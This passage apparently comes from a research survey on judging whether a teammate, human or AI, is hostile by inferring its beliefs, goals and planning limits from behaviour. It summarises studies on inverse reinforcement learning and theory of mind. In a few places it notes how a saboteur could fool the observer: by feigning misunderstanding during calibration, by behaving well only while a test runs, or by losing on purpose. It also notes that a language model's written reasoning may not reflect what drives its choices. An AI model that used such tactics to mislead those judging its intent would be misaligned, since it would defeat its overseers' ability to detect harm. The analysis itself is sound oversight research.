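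The observer can distinguish between the two hypotheses by changing what the teammate believes. Suppose that after the three left loads, the observer tells the teammate that the right chute leads to the depot, and the teammate understands and believes this.

| Teammate's goal | Chute it thinks feeds the depot | P(left) before the message | P(left) after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Right | 0.119 | 0.119 |
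| Cooperative | Left | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Hostile | Right | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Hostile | Left | 0.119 | 0.881 |

After the message, each left load is 7.39 times as probable from an enemy as from a friend, whatever map the friend started with. One left load raises the probability of hostility from 9% to 42%, and a second raises it to 84%. If the teammate loads right twice instead, the probability falls to about 0.2%. The observer learns more from two loads after the message than from any number before it.

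Sending the message is risky in the case in the last row of the table, where a hostile teammate with a false map has been supplying the depot by mistake. The teammate would learn from the message how to do harm. The test also can't distinguish a hostile teammate from a self-interested one that prefers the nearer chute.

The biggest weakness is the assumption that the teammate hears and believes the message. Suppose one mistaken friend in five mishears or disbelieves it. Those friends keep loading left 88% of the time, and the same two left loads now bring the probability of hostility to only 32%. More left loads can't raise it above a third, because hostile teammates and friends who missed the message again behave identically. Some ambiguity remains, though less than before, so the observer needs a separate check that the teammate has understood.

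The message must also address the mistaken belief. A teammate that has misunderstood the levers already knows that the right chute leads to the depot. Repeating this doesn't correct its mistake, so it keeps sending supplies left, and the observer takes that as proof of hostility.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

An observer can sometimes do without the message if the teammate discovers the truth itself and the observer sees what it does next. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) modelled this kind of inference with the example of a student looking for lunch. There are two parking spots for three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round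 the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

The walk was only worth the effort if he hoped to find something he liked better than Korean food. He turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so he wasn't hoping for Lebanese food. He must have wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there. His path shows both a desire for food that never appears in the scene and a false belief about where it was.

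The model reaches this conclusion by treating the student as a planner in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state and has to act on a probability distribution over the possibilities. For each combination of desires and initial beliefs, the model works out what the student would see from where he stands, how he would revise his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and which step he would then choose. The choice follows the Boltzmann rule, with a small cost for every step. For a single step, the calculation is

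P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation).

Repeating this along the path gives a joint probability for every pairing of beliefs and desires. The two can't be worked out separately, because a step towards the far spot may come from a strong desire and a weak belief, or from a mild desire and a confident belief.

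To test the model, Baker and colleagues asked 16 people to rate the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. They compared the full model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, another assumed that walking took no effort, and the last used only cues from his movements.

| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
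|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student's beliefs always true | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that assumed true beliefs naturally failed on beliefs, but it also did worse on desires. If the student had known that the Lebanese truck was in the far spot, walking there and back would have made no sense, so the model could only treat it as noise. Movement cues matched people's belief ratings almost as well as the full model did, which is a reason for caution. As in the earlier maze studies, the figures measure only agreement with human judgement, and the paper acknowledges that people may overestimate how rational others are.

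An observer can tell the student's desires from his beliefs because the student looks round the corner. The chute teammate never sees where its supplies land, so the same calculation would leave the prior probabilities of its desires and beliefs unchanged. The model also assumes that the agent notices everything in its line of sight, revises its beliefs correctly, and keeps the same desires throughout. A teammate that looked at the depot without noticing what was there would violate the first assumption and could look hostile again.

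Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, widened the list of explanations further. They described an agent by its beliefs, the value it places on each outcome, its type of planning, how steeply it discounts the future, and how noisily it chooses. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer all five together.

In one example, someone takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. The walker may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or may have wanted the café and taken the long route to avoid a tempting doughnut shop. The route is good evidence that the walker likes noodles if they were confident the noodle shop was open, but no evidence of this if they knew it was closed.

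Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route and 31 to explain another, on which the walker passed close to a doughnut shop and went in. Participants did not know what the walkers knew. The model's three most plausible types of explanation for each route matched those of the participants, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. In a separate experiment, the researchers told 120 people that the walker had accurate knowledge and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. Explanations based on temptation then ranked highest.

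The same method can infer that an agent prefers the option it chose less often. In a third experiment, an agent went to a doughnut shop twice and a café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, because temptation could explain the doughnut shop visits, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. These margins are narrow, and Evans and colleagues point out that a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences. Considering more explanations makes an observer less likely to reach a false conclusion, but often because it leaves the observer unsure.

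### A wrong model of what actions do

The agents in both of these studies knew how to reach their goals, but people operating unfamiliar machinery often don't. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a way to learn a person's internal dynamics, the person's own model of how actions change the world. Their core assumption is that the person acts almost optimally according to that model.

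The method starts with tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. Q-values then depend on the known reward R and the unknown internal dynamics T:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)], where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

The next state s′ comes from T, so it is the state the person expects, which may differ from the one that follows. The algorithm searches for the T whose Q-values make the person's recorded actions most probable under the Boltzmann rule. The observer can then use this T in ordinary IRL to infer the rewards in new tasks.

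One known task isn't enough to identify a person's internal model. If the person is trying to reach a single target, a model in which every action leads straight to that target explains anything they do. Several tasks rule this out, because the same model has to explain movement towards different targets. Reddy and colleagues could also restrict the search to models close to the real dynamics, but this helps only if the person's errors are of the expected kind.

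The appendix to *Where Do You Think You're Going?* describes simulated users on a 7 × 7 grid, where any square could be the target. The researchers scrambled the users' controls, so that pressing "left" might move a user down. The algorithm's estimate of these mistaken beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks, and it learned much more easily when the controls were scrambled in the same way across the grid. Another simulated user steered a moving point as if inertia did not exist, and the point tended to swing back and forth around the target or fly out of bounds. The algorithm correctly inferred that this user's model had no inertia.

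The researchers then tried to infer the rewards of users with scrambled controls. Standard IRL, which assumed that the users understood the controls, failed to recover the rewards, but it succeeded when it used the learned internal dynamics. A rival method that learned the rewards and the internal dynamics at the same time did better than random but much worse than learning the dynamics first. Reddy and colleagues connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's theoretical result on the difficulty of deducing a person's rationality and rewards together from behaviour.

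In a test with real people, 12 participants played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as though they underestimated gravity. The internal model that best explained their actions had a slower game speed, and so weaker forces, than the real game. The researchers used this model to build an assistant that worked out where each player expected the craft to go next, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With the assistant, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

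This supports the idea that the players had sensible goals but misunderstood the physics. It doesn't prove that the algorithm correctly inferred their beliefs, which nobody could check directly. The assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft might be easier to land for other reasons. The study had no comparison in which the game simply ran slower.

Reddy and colleagues also note that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. Such a teammate would keep making the same mistakes after the observer explained the controls, so it would fail a test that relies on informing it. Giving it practice or assistance would be a fairer test than sending it an explanation.

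Like calibrating β, the method requires the teammate to pursue known goals sincerely. A saboteur that pretended to misunderstand the levers during training would teach the observer a false internal model, which the observer would later use to excuse real sabotage. Even if the teammate is sincere, the observer has to assume that the teammate's understanding stays the same from training to the real task. Separate theorems bound how far a wrong transition model can distort the inferred reward.

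### Options the teammate did not know about

A teammate may understand everything it can see and still overlook an option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

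The mistake comes from which packets the robot includes in the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. If the shopper saw only one packet, the probability of choosing it is 1 whatever they value, so the choice gives no evidence about their preferences. If the robot also includes a better packet that the shopper didn't see, it interprets the same choice as a rejection of that packet.

In the chute example, a teammate that has never noticed the right chute loads left every time. The observer's log-odds of hostility rise by 2 with every load, faster than for the teammate with a false map. Adding the hypothesis that the teammate doesn't know of the right chute helps more here, because it makes slightly different predictions from hostility. A hostile teammate with β = 2 should occasionally load right, so after 20 left loads in a row, the odds have moved by a factor of about 13 towards ignorance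 of the chute. But a hostile teammate with β = 5 almost never loads right, so the same 20 loads move the odds by a factor of only 1.1. The observer can again learn more by pointing out the right chute and watching what happens.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that was wrong about a person's options, using four 20 × 20 grids containing lava. The simulated person picked the best route from a random list, and the robot inferred the person's rewards while assuming a different list. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the true list. The median regret was zero for every type of mismatch, because the robot's error was often too small to change what it did.

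The averages were less reassuring. When the robot's list contained all the person's routes plus a better one, mean regret was 0.23 and the maximum was 1.6. When the person's list lacked the best route and the robot's list lacked some of the person's routes, mean regret was 2.06 and the maximum was 24.7.

The worst cases occurred when the person's choice was the worst route on the robot's list. In one example, the person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long journeys through lava, the opposite of the truth. The chute teammate is in the same position because its only option is the worst on the observer's list.

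The paper also proves that a mismatch can be harmless on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two lists, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the second for the first. The regrets from the two mistakes are then equal and opposite, so the expected regret is zero. This doesn't help an observer that always overestimates what its teammates know, since its mistakes all go in one direction. It also doesn't cover the chute example, where a cooperative teammate would choose differently if it knew about the other chute.

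Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a long list of options, which makes the extreme reversals less likely. An observer looking for hostility should be careful with this advice, because each better option it wrongly adds to the list makes a teammate who didn't know about that option appear to have refused it. The simulations used random lists, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. They also tested one plausible human bias, in which a person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, so the person took a long route through lava, and the robot learned badly wrong rewards, with a regret of 0.67.

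### When the observer is the one who is wrong

Suppose somebody reconnected the depot to the left chute this morning, and the teammate knows but the observer doesn't. A cooperative teammate now loads left 88% of the time, and the observer's log-odds of hostility climb just as they did for the teammate with a false map. This time, telling the teammate to use the right-hand chute makes the misjudgement worse. The teammate knows the message is wrong and keeps supplying the depot, so after two more loads the observer is 84% sure that it is hostile, when it is only better informed.

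The observer can guard against this by including its own ignorance in the inference. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes one method, which applies Bayes' rule to every combination of a goal and an initial state of the world. The method assumes that the agent knows the true state, so only the observer is uncertain about the world.

If the observer allows a 2% chance that its plan of the building is out of date, a cooperative teammate with better information is initially about twice as likely as a hostile one. Both types of teammate load left equally often, before and after the message, so observing these choices can't make the observer more than about a third sure that the teammate is hostile.

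People are good at this kind of reasoning when they know what the agent wants. In a second experiment by Baker and colleagues, 176 people watched an agent search for food carts that were hidden from the participants. They knew the agent's order of preference and had to work out where each cart was. The full model's predictions correlated with their judgements at 0.91. An observer that trusts its teammate can likewise learn from a run of left loads that the depot has moved, but one that is trying to decide whether to trust its teammate can't assume it knows the teammate's goal.

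Records of real behaviour often have missing information. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, an analyst using standard inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time.

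Their method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the decisions to make sense. It first learns one reward function for all the recorded episodes, such as hospital stays, using only the recorded observations. It then freezes that function and adjusts the reward separately for each episode so that the actions look close to optimal, while penalizing large adjustments. A large total adjustment means that a lot of relevant information could be missing.

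The measure gave the expected results in simulated navigation tasks, where the researchers knew which facts they had hidden. It averaged 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one turning, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turnings, and 2.7 when each turning depended on a separate hidden fact. In the first task, standard IRL correctly predicted 68% of the actions near the turning, and the adjusted model predicted 99.6%.

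The researchers also applied the method to real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. With all the recorded measurements, standard IRL matched 63% of the clinicians' actions, while the adjusted model matched 89% with an average adjustment of 5.6. When the researchers kept only the time of each decision, the required adjustment rose to 13.7. Adding measurements that were poor predictors of treatment barely changed the required adjustment.

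Benac and colleagues assume that the clinicians are close to optimal. That may be reasonable for trained doctors, but an observer of a suspicious teammate needs to find out whether it is true. With a large enough adjustment, the method could make any sequence of actions look optimal, including a saboteur's. Even for the doctors, it can't distinguish missing information from poor judgement, and it doesn't recover what was missing. It can show where the recorded information fails to explain the decisions, so that an investigator knows where to look. In the chute example, the investigator would go to the depot to see which chute the supplies come from.

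## Short-sighted and shallow planning

A teammate can have accurate beliefs about the world and still do harm because it doesn't think far enough ahead. Suppose it finds crates one at a time and can take or leave each one. Taking a crate gives the team +1 now and −3 four steps later, perhaps because the crate was holding up a shelf. Leaving it gives 0. A cooperative teammate that looks only three steps ahead sees the gain but not the later loss, so at β = 2 it takes the crate with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1) = 0.88. Suppose also that it never connects the later damage with the crate, so it doesn't learn from the damage.

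The observer assumes the teammate has full foresight. Under that assumption, taking a crate is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to a cooperative teammate and +2 to a hostile one, so the observer expects a cooperative teammate to take it with probability 0.018 and a hostile one with probability 0.98. Each crate taken therefore adds 4 to the log-odds of hostility. The first raises the log-odds from −4.60 to −0.60, a probability of 36%, and the second raises them to 3.40, or about 97%.

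The misjudgement gets worse as the harm the teammate fails to foresee grows. If the delayed harm were 10, the short-sighted teammate would behave as before, because it still couldn't see that harm coming. But a single taking would now add 18 to the log-odds of hostility, and the observer would be practically certain that the teammate was hostile.

### Discounting, short horizons, unfinished searches and slips

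A cooperative teammate might take the crate because it discounts steeply, so it foresees the cost but gives it little weight. With a discount factor of 0.5 per step, a cost of 3 four steps away counts as only 0.19. Or it might have a fixed planning horizon of three steps, counting everything within it in full and ignoring everything beyond it.

The teammate might instead search through possible futures and stop when it runs out of time or effort. Whether it notices a bad consequence depends on how many possibilities there are and how far ahead the consequence is. The same teammate might notice the consequence in an empty storeroom and miss it in a crowded one. Finally, it might have correctly planned to leave the crate but picked it up by accident.

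The Boltzmann rule describes slips reasonably well, because it makes errors independent and serious errors rare. It doesn't describe the other causes, because it applies its noise to the true Q-values, as if the agent had worked out the long-run value of every action correctly and went wrong only when choosing. A planning failure makes the agent's estimate of that value wrong, so the teammate makes the same mistake every time the situation recurs.

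Lowering β toward zero can't fix this because it never raises the rate above half, as with the clumsy teammate at the chutes. To get 88%, the observer would have to set β to −1, which describes an agent that prefers worse actions. A hostile teammate with full foresight and a β of 1 also takes the crate 88% of the time, so with these crates an observer that doesn't know β can't tell this teammate from the short-sighted friend.

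Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star in a maze where the route is easy to find, but settles for the blue one in a maze where the route is hard to find. The stars' true values are the same in both mazes, so they can't explain the change on their own. They warn that a model without limits on planning may attribute the change to different intentions.

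Steep discounting is a less clear case because it is arguably part of what the agent wants. Evans and colleagues used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steep the discounting is. With k = 1 and one-day steps, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they switch to the $100. A "naive" agent doesn't expect this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

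Poor foresight can produce the same pattern in a perfectly patient agent. The economics paper *Myopia and Discounting* considers agents that estimate future rewards from noisy mental simulations. Because the simulations are unreliable, a sensible agent shifts its estimates towards its prior expectations, and shifts them further for more distant events. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, the agent's discounting follows the hyperbolic formula exactly. These agents also reverse their preferences, but they don't want to restrict their future choices, because they have no self-control problem. They discount less when they have more experience or more time to think. An observer could therefore give the teammate more time with the crates and see whether it takes fewer of them.

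Agents with the same goal can also behave differently because they have different discount rates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward function and differ only in how they discount future rewards. Chan and colleagues use theorems and simulations to examine how much misjudging an agent's discount rate or horizon distorts the inferred reward.

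### Bringing the cost closer

The observer can test for short-sightedness by changing when the cost occurs. The table gives the probability that each teammate takes the crate at β = 2, with the sizes of the gain and the cost unchanged.

| Teammate | Cost 4 steps later | 3 steps | 2 steps | 1 step | Immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, full foresight | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
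| Cooperative, looks 3 steps ahead | 0.881 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Cooperative, discount factor 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.777 | 0.622 | 0.269 | 0.018 |
| Hostile, full foresight | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Hostile, looks 3 steps ahead | 0.119 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |

Suppose the observer assigns prior probabilities of 1% to a hostile teammate with full foresight, 10% to a cooperative teammate that looks three steps ahead, and 89% to a cooperative teammate with full foresight. After the teammate twice takes a crate whose cost arrives four steps later, the observer puts the probability of hostility at 11%, compared with 97% under the original list. The observer then arranges for the next crate's cost to arrive after two steps. The probability of hostility rises to 87% if the teammate still takes the crate and falls to 0.2% if the teammate leaves it.

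The teammate that discounts steeply would often fail this version of the test, because it still takes the crate 62% of the time when the harm to the team is two steps away. An observer that hadn't allowed for discounting would judge it hostile. Making the harm immediate avoids this mistake, because every cooperative teammate in the table then leaves the crate. The test also exposes the short-sighted saboteur in the last row, which usually leaves the original crates because it sees only a benefit to the team. However, a teammate that recognises the test can behave well until it is over.

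Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, developed a way to choose such tests. Their simulated players faced a branching tree of hidden rewards, paid to reveal some of them, and then picked a path. The observer knew exactly how the players planned, except for whether they looked one, two or three steps ahead, which it had to work out. It was right 33% of the time in trees two levels deep, which is no better than guessing, but 69% of the time with five levels and 72% with six.

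### Simulating a planner that stops early

When an observer can't rearrange the teammate's work, it can build the teammate's planning limits into its rationality model. Much current research still doesn't do this. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes scoring each possible goal by the costs of two optimal plans, and *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies the Boltzmann rule to the estimated cost of the best plan, given what the agent believes.

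In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled the search an agent carries out when it plans. Each time their agent plans, it draws a random limit on how many states it can examine. It then searches with a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm that gives each state a score f, equal to the distance to that state plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score next. The noisy version picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−f / noise), so it sometimes examines a less promising one. When the agent reaches its limit, it follows the path to the last state it picked. It plans again when it reaches the end of that path or meets something unexpected.

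The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), infers the agent's goal and plan from its behaviour. It starts with many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every observed step, it extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to guesses that predicted the step. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it discards low-weight guesses and copies high-weight ones. It can also revise a guess by proposing a goal close to the agent's current position, or by replanning from the point where the guess and the behaviour diverged. Each goal's estimated probability is its share of the total weight. The observer never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance, because it extends plans only as the agent moves.

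Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on four problems. In Taxi, a driver delivers a passenger. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, and each key can be used only once. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. In Intrusion Detection, an agent attacks computer servers. The first baseline was Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann-rational agents. The second was given the states the agents would visit in advance, which no real observer could have. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the behaviour.

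| Problem | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann baseline | Boltzmann with advance knowledge | Seconds per step, SIPS / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% | 2.6 / 0.16 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.86 / 154 |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% | 4.2 / 64 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28 / 1,069 |

The large gaps between SIPS and the ordinary baseline come mostly from computational limits. The baseline did no better than guessing on two problems because it couldn't finish its calculations over so many states. When it had advance knowledge, it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did at this late stage, but SIPS was usually better earlier on and gave the true goal a higher probability. These results show that SIPS is practical, but they are weak evidence that it handles mistakes better.

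A comparison with people provides better evidence on mistakes. Eight participants judged the agent's goal in ten mazes, including six where the agent took a poor route or failed. Their judgements correlated with SIPS at 0.89 and with the Boltzmann baseline at 0.51, even though the baseline had advance knowledge. In one maze, the agent picked up a key, went the wrong way and came back for another key. People and SIPS then switched to the correct gem, while the baseline stayed with the wrong one. Under Boltzmann noise, an agent is fairly likely to undo its own steps for no reason, so the baseline treated the return as weak evidence about the agent's goal.

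### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

That comparison was a pilot with only eight participants. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran larger experiments in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Their agent plans with a limited budget, as in SIPS, but can also make two other kinds of mistake. At each step, it may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word it wants to spell. It also has a small chance of taking a random action instead of the planned one.

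In the first experiment, 18 people watched 16 journeys through mazes of doors, keys and gems. In one, the agent wanted a red gem behind two locked doors. It used its key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck at the second. As soon as it opened the first door, people concluded that it wanted the red gem, although they knew it could no longer get there. The new model made the same inference, but the Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

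The Boltzmann model made the same error here as the observer with the crates. An agent that planned correctly and wanted the red gem would rarely have put it out of reach, so the failure counted as evidence that the agent wanted something else. Under this model, a teammate who locked everyone out of a storeroom by wasting the last key would seem never to have wanted the team to get in.

In the second experiment, 27 people judged which of five words an agent was trying to spell with blocks. When it stacked "paer", people recognised a misspelt "pear". The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, which the agent could reach from "paer" in fewer moves. Overall, the new model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 in the mazes and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than for the Boltzmann model or for versions that left out one kind of mistake.

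In the mazes, the Boltzmann model was the slightly better match to people when the mistakes were only slips. With the blocks, it also did well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which looks much like a slip. The model seems to work for planning failures that are brief and reversible, but not for those that last or can't be undone.

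The Boltzmann model fit the maze judgements best with a β of 0.125, the lowest value the researchers tried. At that value the agent acts almost at random, and an action that wastes a step is only about 12% less likely than one that doesn't.

People could infer the goal without correctly identifying the mistake. When asked about the last two videos, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the mazes and 70% of those with the blocks, but correctly identified slips in only 20% of cases. Someone deciding whether to blame a teammate may need to distinguish careless planning from a slip of the hand, since the two call for different responses.

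### Inferring how long an agent thinks

Jacob and colleagues treat the amount of thinking as an unknown quantity, which they call a latent inference budget. They assume that the agent uses an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any moment and give its best answer so far. The observer considers every possible stopping time and works out

P(action | reward) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | reward, budget).

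The observer can compute every term in the sum by running one search to the largest budget, because a 20-step search, for example, includes all the shorter ones. The observer then finds the rewards and the distribution of budgets that best explain the actions.

The clearest test used simulated agents in mazes with five exits, with planning budgets that let them search 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of their next moves in new situations, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's fitted values of β hardly differed between the agents. The researchers describe the test as a check under ideal conditions because the agents followed the budget model's assumptions.

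With real people, the gains in prediction were small or absent. In one game, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The budget here was the number of steps of reasoning about what the other person would understand. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. When they grouped rounds of the game by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

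In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, while a rival model that varied how the search explored, rather than how long it ran, predicted between 43.6% and 43.8%. The inferred budgets were more informative than these scores because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move, as we would expect if they measured real thinking.

The chess study assumed that every player wanted to win. If a player had lost on purpose, the model would have had to attribute the bad moves to a small budget. To judge intent, an observer would have to infer the goal and the budget together, but a hostile goal with a large budget can lead to the same moves as a friendly goal with a small one.

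Newer work applies similar ideas to other limits and to robots. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers how limited an agent's memory is while the agent is still acting. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses one to three demonstrations to infer a short program describing what a person was trying to do. A vision-language model proposes programs, and a robot planner scores how sensible the demonstration would have been under each one. It scores the choice of strategy separately from the quality of the movements, so a clumsy movement needn't count against a sensible strategy. The success rate on new tasks was higher than for robots that used a vision-language model without this scoring, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three.

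### Language models that look ahead but don't act on it

Some AI teammates do plan only a short way ahead. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play a board game won by the first player to place four pieces in a row. They could read the full written reasoning of 14 models, and they extracted every sequence of moves considered in it. On average, the longest sequence was 1.8 moves, counting both players' moves, compared with 4 to 6 for human players in earlier research.

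The researchers then compared two explanations of the models' choices. One used everything in the written search, and the other judged each candidate move only by the position immediately after it. The short-sighted explanation fitted every language model better. When only one explanation predicted the move correctly, it was the short-sighted one 1,236 times and the fuller one 512 times. Removing paragraphs from the written reasoning also suggested that the choice of move depended mainly on the shallow parts. The study included models such as DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, so its figures may not hold for newer ones.

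This makes intent harder to judge in the crate example. A language model could write that taking the crate will damage the shelf four steps later and then take it anyway, because that part of its reasoning had little effect on its choice. An observer reading the text would conclude that the teammate foresaw the harm and accepted it. Writing such a warning and then ignoring it would usually be good evidence of intent in a human colleague, but with a model like those in the study, the observer would first need to check whether such warnings normally change what the model does.

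### What it costs to model the planner

Simulating a planner takes a lot of computation. Dubey and colleagues note that the computation needed for exact planning grows exponentially with the horizon. Zandonati and colleagues couldn't calculate the exact likelihood of a demonstration because scoring each program means solving many long planning problems. Instead, they used an approximation that runs on graphics processors.

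Human observers have similar limits. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) asked 47 adults to work out which item an agent was collecting parts for. Their judgements correlated at 0.77 with a model that included every possible plan, and at 0.92 with one that favoured easily predicted plans. The first model tended to fit people less well when the agent had more parts left to collect. The researchers designed the tasks to make the models' predictions differ, so the gap may be smaller in everyday situations.

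An observer that plans less far ahead than its teammate can also mistake cooperation for hostility. Suppose taking a crate loses the team 1 unit of reward now but gains it 3 units four steps later. A cooperative teammate with full foresight takes the crate 98% of the time. An observer that looks only three steps ahead sees only the loss, so each crate taken adds 2 to its log-odds that the teammate is hostile. After three crates, it is 80% sure that the teammate is a saboteur.

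The observer's planner also has to resemble the teammate's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on agents that didn't match its assumptions. SIPS assumed an average budget of about 38 states. When the real average was about 8, its accuracy in the mazes fell from 73% to 53%. When the agents stacking blocks used a cruder estimate of the distance to their goal than SIPS assumed, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. The researchers attributed part of the loss to how random the agents' behaviour was. SIPS did better with five people, identifying their goals 79% of the time in the mazes and 73% of the time with the blocks. The observer may need yet another planner for a language model that considers many moves but looks only one step ahead.

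## How large the error in the inferred reward can be

No rationality model matches a real teammate exactly, so an observer needs to know how large an error in the inferred reward a mismatch can cause. If small mismatches cause only small errors, a roughly accurate model is good enough. Published results on this seem to conflict. In some, the error shrinks steadily as the model improves, while others prove that even a tiny mismatch can rule out any useful guarantee about the error.

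### Doing worse than the prior

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many kinds of bias in the same setting. They started from the Bellman equation, which a planner uses to work out the value of each state:

V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)),

where the planner takes the maximum over actions and the sum over possible next states. Changing one part of the equation at a time produced simulated people with different biases.

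| Part changed | Bias | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Makes random errors, with costlier ones rarer |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Treats the likeliest outcome as nearly certain |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Rewards | Prospect bias | Weighs losses and gains differently |
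| Sum of rewards over time | Extremal | Cares about the best single moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Myopia | Gives distant rewards too little weight, or none |

The people had to be simulated, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check an inferred one against it. The main test used 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 actions and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so none of the errors came from approximation.

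Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, which is −ln of the probability the observer gives to the true reward. An observer that gives equal probability to 64 candidate rewards has a log loss of 4.16. An observer that is certain and correct scores 0, and the loss has no upper limit for one that is confidently wrong.

An observer that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational did far worse than one that knew their bias. In some cases the first observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. For example, an observer of the chute teammate with a false map starts by giving cooperation a probability of 99%, for a log loss of 0.01. After ten loads it is almost certain of the wrong answer, and its log loss is about 10.6.

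Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, so a score worse than the prior's doesn't mean that the observer's best guess is usually worse than chance. Log loss is still a suitable measure for an observer that acts on its confidence, for example by expelling a teammate once it is 95% sure.

An observer with an imperfect model could still avoid most of this error. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann noise. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also helped, such as a fixed planning horizon for a person who discounted future rewards steeply.

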